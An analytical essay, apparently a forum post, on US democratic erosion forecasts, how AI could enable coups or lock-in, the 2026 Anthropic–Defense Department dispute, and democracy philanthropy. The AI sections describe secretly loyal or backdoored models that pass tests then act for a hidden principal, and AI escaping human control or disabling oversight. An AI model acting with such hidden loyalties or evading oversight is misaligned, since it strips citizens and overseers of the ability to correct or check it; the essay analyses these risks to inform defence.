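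The two forecasts that moved most are hard to reconcile, and neither is much use for planning. On Manifold, the probability that the United States would still be a liberal democracy fell by 21 points, but the probability that Trump's second term would end democracy "as we know it" also fell, by 25 points. According to the March post, a proposed rule change caused an 18-point drop in the liberal democracy market. A commenter who had once been Manifold's top trader complained that many of these questions leave the outcome to the question writer's opinion.

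### Why a market can leave a wrong price alone

On a real-money site such as Polymarket, a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 5 cents implies a 5 per cent chance. Suppose the true chance is 1 per cent and the answer will come in four years. A trader who knows this can bet against the event for 95 cents, or put the same money in a savings account at 4 per cent interest:

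expected value of the bet = 0.99 × $1 = 99 cents, a gain of 4 cents

value of the savings = 95 cents × 1.04⁴ = $1.11, a gain of 16 cents

The bet earns about 1 per cent a year, so the trader puts the money in the bank instead and the price stays at 5 cents. On these numbers, the price would have to rise above about 15 cents for betting against the event to earn more than saving.

This problem makes unlikely disasters look more likely than they are, as a commenter pointed out, although the March post cited it as a reason why markets are too slow to reflect democratic decline. The post itself cites a study by Lionel Page and Robert Clemen of 1,787 markets on the betting site Intrade, which found that traders overpriced unlikely events and underpriced likely ones when the outcome was far off. Since September 2025, Polymarket has paid 4 per cent a year on long-term political bets, which should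 remove much of the problem there.

Metaculus doesn't have this problem, because forecasters stake no money. Someone who believes the chance is 1 per cent can enter 1 per cent, and the site scores them on accuracy. Interest rates therefore can't explain why Metaculus gave Trump a 3 per cent chance of holding power beyond 2028. Its forecasts can still be poor for other reasons, such as a vague question or too few participants. Manifold uses play money that nobody can put in a bank, but a long bet still ties up funds a trader could use elsewhere on the site.

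### How often countries recover

V-Dem's researchers use "autocratization" to mean a substantial move away from democracy, whether it starts in a democracy or a dictatorship. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) defines a turnaround as autocratization that is closely followed by, and linked to, democratization. Nord (2025) counted 198 episodes of autocratization between 1900 and 2023, and 102 of them (52 per cent) became turnarounds. The share over the last 30 years was 73 per cent, according to the study's published version (2025), and 90 per cent of turnarounds restored or improved on the earlier level of democracy.

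The October post originally reversed the proportions, giving 70 per cent as the share of cases that ended in full autocratization. Its author had taken the figure from someone described as an expert, and later corrected it to about 30 per cent.

Neither number is the right one for a democracy, because the 73 per cent includes dictatorships that became harsher and then relaxed. A V-Dem policy brief from January 2025 separates out the episodes that began in democracies. Over the last 30 years, 42 per cent of those episodes ended in a breakdown of democracy followed by a recovery, and this was 54 per cent of all the breakdowns. Together the two figures imply that, of every 100 democracies that began to erode:

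- 22 avoided breakdown
- 42 broke down and then recovered
- 36 broke down and hadn't recovered

The political scientist Nic Cheeseman uses a stricter test of recovery. He looked at countries that had gone from democracy to authoritarian rule and back since 1994, and checked whether they maintained their regained level of democracy for five years. He told McCammon (2026), in *After backsliding democracy often comes back weaker and more fragile*, that about 90 per cent did not. V-Dem's finding can also be true, because V-Dem would count a country that recovers and slips back three years later as a turnaround, while Cheeseman would count it as a failure.

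Neither figure applies well to the United States. The countries Cheeseman studied had all spent time under authoritarian rule, and most scholars don't think the United States has reached that point. Strong courts and a long democratic history have also helped other countries avoid breakdown. Wealth seems to make erosion less likely to start, but it hasn't protected countries once erosion was under way.

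### What the midterms showed

Before the November 2026 midterms, people feared that federal agents would intimidate voters, that officials would seize ballots and that Trump would reject the results. Voting went ahead without widespread disruption, according to NPR's *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* (2026). However, New Mexico officials received reports of Justice Department monitors questioning voters around Albuquerque. As it became clear that his party was losing both chambers of Congress, Trump said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results.

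Courts and state officials had a lot to do with this. The Supreme Court refused an emergency request to set aside 20,000 ballots in California (McFaul 2026, *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break*). Robert Shapiro, a political scientist at Columbia University, stressed that the Constitution leaves the running of elections to the states (Willard 2026, *After the 'blue wave,' what is the state of American democracy?*). That protection will still exist in 2028.

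The midterms are much weaker evidence about what would happen in a close election. Brendan Nyhan, co-director of Bright Line Watch, said in *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms* (Langfitt 2026) that such a clear result was hard to deny. His group's experts had widely expected prominent Republicans to deny it anyway, so they were again too pessimistic. Nyhan also doubted that voters were mainly rejecting Trump's attacks on democracy. A more popular president might have attacked the same institutions and kept Congress.

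Some scholars think the election result hardly changes the assessment of American democracy. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue that Trump's second term turned the United States into a mild case of competitive authoritarianism, in which elections are real but the government abuses its power to tilt them. Shortly before the vote, Way told Bacon, in *America's Authoritarian Era Won't End Next Week*, that this description would still apply even if Democrats won. Opposition parties sometimes win in such systems, as Hungary's did in 2026.

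Way is right that one defeat can't disprove the theory, but it should still count against it. Suppose someone thought there was a 40 per cent chance that US elections were seriously tilted. Suppose also that an unpopular governing party would lose and accept defeat 90 per cent of the time under fair elections, and 60 per cent of the time under tilted ones. After the midterms, that person should lower the 40 per cent to:

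(0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 31 per cent

The inputs are invented, but they show why a Democratic win should reassure people somewhat without settling the argument.

District maps are the best evidence of a tilt. Way estimated that Trump's redistricting campaign disadvantaged Democrats by about ten House seats. Most Texas voters backed Democrats, but the party won only 14 of the state's 38 seats, according to The New Republic's *Democrats Won. Democracy Still Hasn't* (2026). Democrats gerrymander too, and they hold 48 of California's 52 seats. A ten-seat disadvantage didn't change control of the House in a landslide, but it could easily do so in a close election.

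The election also had less outside scrutiny than usual. ZDFheute's *Wahlen in den USA* (2026) reported that, for the first time, the US government didn't invite observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which had monitored 12 federal elections since 2002.

### Why some people are less worried

Kurt Weyland, who studies democracy and authoritarianism at the University of Texas, was optimistic months before the midterms. In KIOS's *Concerns over autocracy in the U.S. continue to grow* (2026), he compared Trump's first months back in office to a "steamroller" but said resistance had since grown. For example, the comedian Jimmy Kimmel was back on television despite pressure from a federal regulator, and was still mocking the president. Weyland also thought public anger over the killing of two citizens by federal agents in Minneapolis would limit such aggressive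 tactics.

The law professor Jonathan Turley has a different objection. He thinks Trump has legitimate complaints about liberal bias in universities and the media, though he doesn't defend all of Trump's methods. This is partly a disagreement about values, so forecasts can't resolve it.

Some skilled forecasters were also doubtful. According to a commenter on the October post, Semiotic Rivalry, one of Manifold's best forecasters, wouldn't put the chance of an authoritarian takeover above 5 per cent unless the administration openly disobeyed the Supreme Court, or at least Republicans abolished the Senate filibuster. The commenter also relayed the argument that people who predict dictatorship aren't moving abroad or buying guns. That argument is weak, since emigrating is expensive and someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent might sensibly stay.

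Semiotic Rivalry's warning signs are more useful because anyone can check them. The filibuster has survived, and in 2026 the Supreme Court blocked Trump's attempt to remove Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve's board. A court has held part of the executive branch in contempt, and the conduct behind that ruling is a worrying step towards open defiance, but it falls short of defying the Supreme Court.

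Much of the disagreement arises because people have different dangers in mind. Semiotic Rivalry estimated the chance of a takeover. Levitsky and Way describe a slower abuse of power that could continue even if the filibuster survived and the president obeyed the Supreme Court, so someone could accept both views.

### Estimates for 2032

In July 2026, Bright Line Watch asked its experts how likely each of four descriptions was to fit the United States in 2032. On average they gave:

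| The United States in 2032 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Free and fair elections, strong checks on power | 24% |
| Free and fair elections, moderate checks | 41% |
| Unfair elections, weak checks | 27% |
| Leaders whom voters can't remove, no real checks | 8% |

The last two add up to 35 per cent, which is probably too high given the experts' past pessimism, their party imbalance and the fairly normal midterms that followed. As a matter of judgement rather than calculation, 15 to 30 per cent is defensible for unfair elections and weak checks or worse, including a few per cent for rulers whom voters can't remove.

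Forecasts of specific events should also distinguish attempts from successes. Experts saw about an even chance that the Justice Department would announce an investigation or prosecution of a leading opposition politician in 2027–2028. If it did, they saw a 79 per cent chance of charges (about 39 per cent overall) but only a 7 per cent chance of a conviction by 2030. For more drastic events, such as a president suspending the right to challenge detention in court, they put the overall chance of success between 1 and 10 per cent.

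The experts expected the next presidential election to matter more than anything that had happened so far. They predicted a democracy rating of 72 in 2032 if a Democrat wins in 2028, 67 if a Republican without Trump's endorsement wins, and 49 if a Republican with his endorsement does. The gap between 72 and 49 is larger than the rating's whole fall after Trump returned to office. The experts' party loyalties are also more likely to distort this forecast than their others.

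## Would democratic erosion make advanced AI more dangerous?

Democratic erosion could make advanced AI more dangerous in two ways. A leader already facing weak courts and a weak legislature could use AI to remove the remaining checks on their power. A government that is hard to restrain could also manage AI badly, for instance by punishing people who warn about it. The first danger depends on AI systems that mostly don't exist yet. The second is easier to study, because in 2026 the US government tried to cut off an AI company that had refused to drop two limits on military use.

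### How AI could help a leader escape limits on power

Rulers depend on police and officials to carry out orders such as arresting a judge or throwing out ballots, and some of them may refuse, as Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, did after the 2020 election. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check even in an established democracy. They mean AI that outperforms top human experts in areas such as strategy, cyberattacks and weapons development.

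Advanced AI could replace the officials who can hold a president back by refusing his orders. Today, a president who fires a thousand officials for disobeying him also loses the people who know how to run the agency. If AI could do their jobs, he would lose very little, and his staff could set it up to obey only him. Officials also leak documents and testify to Congress, which an obedient AI system would not do.

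Forethought's "AI-Enabled Coups" also warns that someone involved in training an AI system could make it secretly loyal to them. The system would behave normally in tests and everyday work, then act for that person when an opportunity came. If AI systems help build their successors, the loyalty could spread to later models without anyone inserting it again. An army could buy such a system without knowing whom it served.

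Exclusive access to the strongest models is a simpler danger. In most political conflicts, both sides can hire good lawyers, strategists and security experts. If a small group controlled those models and everyone else had much weaker ones, the group would have an advantage that its opponents couldn't easily overcome by spending more. That advantage could grow quickly if AI did much of the work of AI research.

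None of this requires tanks outside the legislature. In an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, Davidson distinguished military coups and private AI-controlled forces from "autocratisation", in which elected leaders use AI to dismantle checks and balances. An elected leader already has lawful command of the agencies, so he can introduce AI through ordinary purchasing. It might go like this:

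1. The government buys AI for intelligence, policing and military planning, and cuts staff.
2. The contracts require the systems to follow instructions from the top, with few outside checks.
3. The leader gives an order that many of the former staff would have refused, and the systems carry it out.
4. Surveillance makes it harder for opponents to organise, although elections continue.
5. A court objects, but the agencies that would enforce its ruling now run on the same systems.

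Democratic erosion matters most at the second step, when the systems are installed. Strong courts, inspectors and congressional committees could insist on safeguards at that point, but if erosion has weakened them, they might not find out what the contracts say.

Some of the necessary technology exists, but not the parts that would replace force or give one group a decisive lead. The right-hand column below is a judgement about late 2026.

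| Task | What it requires | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Watching large numbers of citizens | Linking and reading huge amounts of personal data | Largely |
| Replacing analysts and officials | Reliable work on long tasks with little checking | Partly |
| Replacing soldiers and police | Dependable autonomous weapons and robots in large numbers | No |
| Hidden loyalty | A secret aim that survives testing and guides a long plan | Only much simpler hidden behaviours |
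| Decisive exclusive access | Models far stronger than anything opponents can get | Restricted access exists, a decisive lead doesn't |

According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Anthropic said in February 2026 that the best current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. It said this during a dispute, but a company that sells AI to the military has little reason to understate what its product can do.

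Exclusive access to advanced AI has already happened on a small scale. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By 9 June the public could use Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. Two months isn't long enough to take over a country with today's AI, but the same lead could matter far more if AI research became much faster.

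Leaders have eroded democracies for a century without AI by relying on loyal people. AI might speed this up a little, but its larger effect would probably be to make the erosion harder to undo afterwards.

### Why AI-backed rule might last

Lock-in means a state of affairs, such as rule by one group, that becomes very hard to reverse. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote about an extreme version, a global totalitarian regime that lasts extremely long. Even short-lived regimes can do terrible damage. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years and murdered about a quarter of its people, according to 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism*.

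Totalitarian regimes have rarely lasted more than a few decades. 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) attributes their falls to domestic resistance, war, or succession problems. AI could reduce all three threats. Surveillance could catch resistance early, and better weapons could deter or defeat foreign enemies. *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (Clare, 2024) suggests that a regime could also encode its ideology and aims in an AI system that outlives its founder. Stalin's death let his successors relax some of his policies, and such a system could prevent a similar change in a future regime.

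But the dictatorship's founder would have to trust an AI system with more power than he'd give any human heir, and nobody knows how to guarantee that the system would keep pursuing his aims for decades. If it didn't, he would have handed his country to a system that no longer served anyone.

Althaus reports in *David Althaus's Shortform* that Clare puts the chance of a totalitarian regime controlling the world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000. No such regime has ever existed, so the number is a judgement rather than a historical rate. Clare is optimistic partly because a lasting totalitarian superpower would be bad for nearly everyone else, which gives other countries a strong incentive to prevent it. Althaus thinks the risk is considerably higher, though he admits he hasn't thought about it much. He is also estimating a broader risk, totalitarian control of a substantial part of humanity's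 future.

Neither estimate fits the American question well. An administration that used AI to stay in power for 30 years wouldn't count towards Clare's 1 in 30,000, because its rule would be neither global nor endless. But it could still decide how the most powerful AI gets built and who may use it. Other countries' incentive to resist is also less reassuring if the regime has the best AI, because they might be unable to stop it.

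The chance of serious erosion by 2032 is 15 to 30 per cent. The chance of lock-in is much lower, though probably still much higher than 1 in 30,000. Most erosion would fall well short of lock-in, which would require AI to reach the missing capabilities while the wrong people held power. Those people would also have to keep control of the AI.

### How a less restrained government could make AI less safe

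Democratic erosion makes bad decisions about AI harder to notice as well as to reverse. Governments learn that an AI system is dangerous partly from engineers who report problems and outside testers who publish failures. If those people expect retaliation, the government will hear less, including about dangers that threaten the government itself.

Developers may also find it harder to refuse a dangerous request from the government. A company can normally turn down a contract and lose only that sale, but a government that can also take away the company's other customers can put much more pressure on it to agree.

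Democratic erosion could also weaken international agreements to limit AI. Each country needs to know whether the others are cheating, and in a democracy, journalists, legislators and whistleblowers make cheating harder to hide. A president who can silence them can break a promise more easily, so foreign governments have less reason to trust it. This effect may be modest, since the United States signed nuclear arms treaties with the Soviet Union, which had no free press, and relied heavily on satellites to check compliance.

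A less restrained government could sometimes act faster on safety, but speed only helps if its leaders have good information and want to reduce the danger. Both become less likely when leaders punish critics.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

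These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model the department had installed.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them as well. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from sensitive military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

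Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism and announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The department then issued designations under two laws, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

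The government holds that elected leaders decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a supplier has no veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call them in real time for permission to go beyond one of the limits. Having to make that call would be a serious problem in the middle of a battle. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned another vendor about Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

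Some of the government's supporters make a narrower case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and that courts should review national security decisions. But he argues that if a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses, it creates too much uncertainty.

Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing. It also argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit, because AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to deal with. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier. Because the department could buy its AI elsewhere, it is hard to describe the company's position as a veto over the military. By 1 May the department had agreed to use models and services from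 xAI, Google and six other companies in classified systems, according to Harris and Cho.

Michael has since described the limits more broadly. On CNBC in November, he said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judge mentioned only surveillance and autonomous warfare when describing the final negotiations.

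The two courts reached opposite results:

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal court of appeals |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 2–1, 25 September |
| Main reason | Illegal punishment for criticism | Anthropic might restrict what Claude can do |
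| Effect | Cancelled this designation and the wider ban on contractors | Department can remove Claude and bar it from defence work |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco had temporarily blocked the measures in March. She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Her final ruling, in August, was more detailed. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo by Michael, and the government had since abandoned the claim that Anthropic could secretly get into models already in use. Michael's memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a possible contract, saying "we are very close here".

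The appeals court was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, weighing one company's financial losses against the management of military AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to prevent uses that the department considered authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but held that the law concerns a supplier's conduct, not its motives.

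Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The judges didn't divide neatly by party. Trump nominated both judges in the majority and Biden nominated Lin, but George H. W. Bush nominated Henderson.

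Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, and the appeals judges said they did not disagree with Lin's conclusions. The rulings are still awkward to reconcile, because both designations arose from the same dispute in the same week, and the appeals court rejected Anthropic's free speech claim as well as its reading of the law.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

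The dispute is evidence both for and against erosion. A federal judge found that the government had illegally punished a company for criticising it about AI safety, and the government's own memo supports her finding. Such punishment is close to the abuse of power that Levitsky and Way describe. Lin's March ruling also noted that outside groups had described a chilling effect on open discussion of AI safety, according to *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*.

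But the checks worked fairly well. Lin stopped the main measures within a month, and the government complied at least partly, restoring Claude to its purchasing lists. Trump had Amodei to dinner in September. In October Anthropic announced a new deal to sell Claude to all three branches of government at a 40 per cent discount, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

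The company's annualised revenue also rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, and Claude became the most popular free app on Apple's US store the day after Trump's order. A smaller developer, or a research group that relied on federal grants, might not have survived long enough to win in court. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors who rely on Claude still face legal risk unless Anthropic wins its challenge.

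The dispute depends on how much protection the word "lawful" gives. "All lawful uses" is a sensible standard if Congress updates surveillance law and courts enforce it, and elected politicians are then better placed than a company's executives to set limits. But if the president's lawyers decide what is lawful and nobody can effectively challenge them, the phrase rules out very little, so democratic erosion strengthens Anthropic's side of the argument. The Forethought paper gives the government's side some support, though, because it warns of power grabs by the heads of AI companies as well as by heads of state. A company that could control how an army used its AI would be dangerous too.

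### Should democracies lead in AI?

The hope of beating hostile countries to advanced AI, which won Trump some support among effective altruists in 2024, belongs to a wider argument with four premises:

- Whoever leads in advanced AI will gain a great deal of power.
- A democracy would be less likely than a dictatorship to abuse that power.
- Government policy can preserve the lead, for instance through limits on chip exports.
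- Trying to stay ahead won't add so much danger of an AI disaster that it cancels the benefit.

Democratic erosion weakens the second premise. The reason to trust a democracy with this power is that voters, courts and journalists can restrain the people who hold it, not that Americans are naturally better than anyone else. When those restraints weaken, so does the reason for trust. Amodei accepts much of this. In a January 2026 essay, he called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies".

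Defenders of the argument reply that even an eroded United States would be much freer than China. They're right on current evidence. Trump's party just lost the legislature in an election, which couldn't happen to China's rulers, and the United States still scores far above China on V-Dem's liberal democracy index.

The reply shows who it would be better to have in front. It doesn't show how much risk is worth taking to keep them there. Suppose the chance that the leading country uses AI to lock in authoritarian rule is 5 per cent for a healthy United States, 25 per cent for an eroded one and 50 per cent for China. Suppose also that racing makes an American lead 20 percentage points more likely. Racing then reduces the chance of lock-in by:

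healthy United States: 0.20 × (50 − 5) = 9 points

eroded United States: 0.20 × (50 − 25) = 5 points

If racing also added 7 percentage points to the chance of losing control of AI, and the two disasters were equally bad, racing would be worth it for the healthy country but not for the eroded one. These numbers are invented, but the answer changes even though China is worse than the United States in both cases.

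A moderate risk of erosion has less effect than one might expect. With a 20 per cent chance of erosion, the average chance of lock-in under American leadership would be 9 per cent, and racing would still reduce the overall risk by 8.2 percentage points. Someone who thought before 2025 that racing was clearly worthwhile needn't change their mind because of the forecasts, but someone who thought it was a close call might.

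Elections could repair American democracy within a few years, but that may be too late if AI becomes powerful enough for lock-in before then. If several democracies shared the lead in AI, that lead would depend less on any one country's politics. This is partly realistic, since making advanced chips already requires Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, but most leading AI developers are still American.

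### If AI escaped human control, would politics matter?

Many people in AI safety worry most about AI that escapes human control. Such a system would threaten Americans and Chinese people alike, and free elections wouldn't bring it under control. On this view, technical safety should take priority over the form of government.

The two dangers are also in some tension, because a ruler can seize power with AI only if the AI does what he wants. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that a successful coup would be evidence that alignment, the effort to make AI follow human intentions, was working. The systems would have been capable of taking over a country, but would have given that power to the people directing them.

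But the same commenter thought that a human coup attempt would make it much easier for AI to seize power. The plotters would have to trust AI to carry out the coup, and they couldn't easily use other people to control it at the same time. This argument is persuasive for a sudden coup but applies less to gradual erosion, where plenty of human staff would remain.

How much politics matters depends on how likely people think loss of control is:

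total danger = chance of losing control + (chance of keeping control × chance that rulers then abuse it)

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that rulers will abuse advanced AI if people keep control of it. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 50 per cent gets a combined risk of 55 per cent, and abuse accounts for an eleventh of it. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 5 per cent gets a combined risk of 14.5 per cent, and abuse accounts for about two-thirds of it. So the more optimistic people are about technical safety, the more they should worry about who controls the AI.

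The sum treats the two terms as separate, but erosion could raise both by intimidating critics and letting officials press developers to remove safeguards. The evidence for this is thin. Executive power can also be useful in an emergency. The export controls of June 2026 cut off all of Anthropic's customers from its newest models. If those models had been dangerously out of control, people would have welcomed such a quick response.

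On balance, the objection is right that democracy won't solve the technical problem. A badly designed system could escape from even the best-governed country. But a country's form of government affects whether warnings reach people who can act on them, and what happens if the technical work succeeds.

### Measures that help with both dangers

Building AI that refuses clearly unlawful orders, whoever gives them, is the most direct safeguard against AI-enabled coups. It would preserve some of the protection that human officials provide now. The same training would also reduce the risk of losing control of AI if it made systems reliably unwilling to break into computers or disable oversight for their own purposes.

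Training an AI model to refuse unlawful orders is hard because lawyers disagree about what is lawful, and a president can usually find one who approves of his plan. A short list of clear cases to refuse, such as helping to cancel an election or carrying out an action that a final court ruling has forbidden, would work better than a general instruction to obey the law. A government that possesses the model might also retrain it to comply, so someone outside the chain of command would need to check that it still refuses.

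The Anthropic rulings create another difficulty, because the appeals court upheld the designation on the grounds that Anthropic might stop Claude from doing things the department considered authorised. Unless the full court changes that ruling, a developer that builds in refusals based on its own reading of the law could face the same treatment, even though a system that refused only unlawful orders would be consistent with "all lawful uses" and the department shouldn't object to it in principle. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic made a similar point, in its request for a rehearing, about companies that refuse the Pentagon's demands.

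Congress could solve part of this by setting legal limits on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance of Americans, which would take the decision away from both the company and the department. The new Congress could pass such a law, although Trump could veto it.

Independent tests for hidden aims in AI models are useful whether someone planted the aims or they arose by accident in training, and so is protection for whistleblowers. Strong security at AI companies makes models harder to steal or tamper with. Militaries can also divide control of autonomous weapons among several commands, so that no single faulty system or disloyal general controls enough of them to take over.

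Some proposals reduce one danger and increase the other. Giving Congress, the courts and outside inspectors access to the strongest models would prevent the president from having them to himself, but it would also create more copies to protect. Merging the leading developers into a single government project could end the race between American companies and make security easier, but it would give the president exclusive access to the strongest AI in the country. Anyone who takes erosion seriously should therefore want several developers and outside inspectors, even if the developers race somewhat faster as a result.

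## Should money and people move from AI governance to protecting democracy?

Most people who already work on AI governance probably shouldn't switch to protecting democracy, though there is a reasonable case for moving some money. Even if democratic erosion makes advanced AI more dangerous, a donor still has to consider what another grant would change. Democracy work in the United States already attracts billions of dollars a year, and nobody knows how much any of it reduces the chance of erosion.

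### The case for moving resources

Democratic erosion would hurt every cause that needs a competent government or the freedom to criticise one. It could also hurt effective altruism's own finances. *Destabilization of the United States* points out that Dustin Moskovitz, the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, held most of his wealth in Facebook shares, and that an authoritarian president could shut the company down or destroy most of its value. That risk is real, but a donor can reduce it by selling some shares, which is much easier than protecting democracy.

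A second argument is that acting early costs less and is more likely to succeed. *How To Safeguard Democracy*, a post by a founder of a small effective altruist initiative on the subject, describes how democratic erosion tends to proceed. A government starts with powers it already has. It cuts its opponents' funding, replaces officials, and brings lawsuits that exhaust critics even when the critics win. Later it changes the rules for the press and elections. By then the courts, newspapers and elections its opponents rely on are weaker, so a lawsuit against the government costs more and is less likely to succeed than it would have been earlier.

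The easiest time to protect democracy in the United States has probably passed, since the country's V-Dem scores have already fallen a lot. But courts still rule against the president, and his opponents are about to control Congress, so work done before the 2028 election could still count as early.

The third argument is that effective altruists could bring to democracy work the kinds of organizations they built in global health. These include GiveWell, which compares charities by how much good they do per dollar, and incubators that start new charities where research suggests a gap. Democracy donors had few organizations like these. Effektiv Spenden, a German donation platform with roots in effective altruism, found no systematic evaluation of ways to protect democracy, so it helped launch an evaluator called Power for Democracies.

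### What Power for Democracies recommends

Markus Beeko, who led Amnesty International in Germany, founded Power for Democracies, a Berlin-based evaluator, with two philanthropy advisers from the effective altruism world, according to its job posting *We are hiring the Knowledge and Research Team*. The group's first recommendations took nine months. Researchers chose seven priority countries, including the United States, and scanned the research on about 35 tactics. Two researchers then separately scored each organisation under consideration.

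They found reasonable evidence for nonviolent resistance, strategic litigation (lawsuits meant to change the law or how a government behaves) and campaigns for legal reform. The evidence for training journalists was weaker. For many other tactics, researchers have measured only short-term results in controlled settings. Power for Democracies' research director wrote in *What I Learned Trying to Find the Most Effective Democracy Charities* that for most tactics in most countries, nobody has rigorously shown a large effect on democracy.

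The first three picks were the Media and Law Studies Association in Turkey, the Centro de Estudios Legales y Sociales in Argentina, and Freedom2Vote in the United States. The Turkish and Argentine groups may be excellent, but better courts in Argentina would do very little to change how Washington handles AI. Only Freedom2Vote has a direct connection to US politics. A reader reasonably asked how higher turnout counters authoritarianism when people who rarely vote have been some of Trump's strongest supporters. Helping people vote may be worthwhile in itself without changing the chance of democratic erosion.

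Power for Democracies also did a quicker review for the 2026 midterms, covering threats such as immigration agents near polling places and lies about the count. Power for Democracies' *What are high leverage tactics for US election protection* names four promising tactics:

| Tactic | Some of the evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, lawyers and poll monitors in contested districts | A field experiment in Colombia, where citizen observers increased reports of irregularities and seemed to deter vote manipulation | Evidence on intimidation by security forces |
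| Election officials explaining security measures early | A survey experiment with 10,000 Americans, which found more trust | Evidence on behaviour |
| Warning voters about false claims in advance, with local fact-checking | Dozens of survey experiments | Evidence on voting |
| Trusted local people as "safety ambassadors" | A nationwide randomised trial in Nigeria, which found less violence and higher turnout | US evidence |

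The review took less than a month and relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude to find studies, although staff checked the sources. A tactic could pass with one credible example. Power for Democracies dropped litigation, one of the tactics with the best evidence, because it thought a few million extra dollars in 2026 were unlikely to matter. A new US donor may therefore add less by funding litigation than by funding most other tactics.

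A critic on the EA Forum objected to the reviewers' use of a series of filters, because how much good a tactic does depends on several factors multiplied together. Suppose one tactic prevents a problem with a 50 per cent chance of doing 1 unit of harm, and another prevents a problem with a 2 per cent chance of doing 100 units. Both could pass every filter, yet the second prevents four times as much expected harm (2 units against 0.5). The critic thought this matters a lot for democracy, because most of the expected damage comes from unlikely disasters.

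Power for Democracies replied that the field lacks basic data, so any probabilities would be largely guesswork. It also said that most of the threats it studied have happened before, in the United States or elsewhere. The critic is right about the arithmetic, because a donor who refuses to guess the probabilities still has to choose a grant, and that choice implies a guess.

The midterms didn't settle which tactics work, because nobody can observe what would have happened with fewer monitors.

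### What Focus for Democracy recommends

Focus for Democracy advises American donors and can estimate the cost of its results. Its more than 20,000 donors have given over $200 million to programmes it recommends since the 2020 election cycle, according to its *Who We Are + What We Do*. Most of its work supports nonpartisan programmes such as voter registration. A smaller part helps candidates it considers pro-democracy, so the organisation as a whole isn't nonpartisan in the sense used here.

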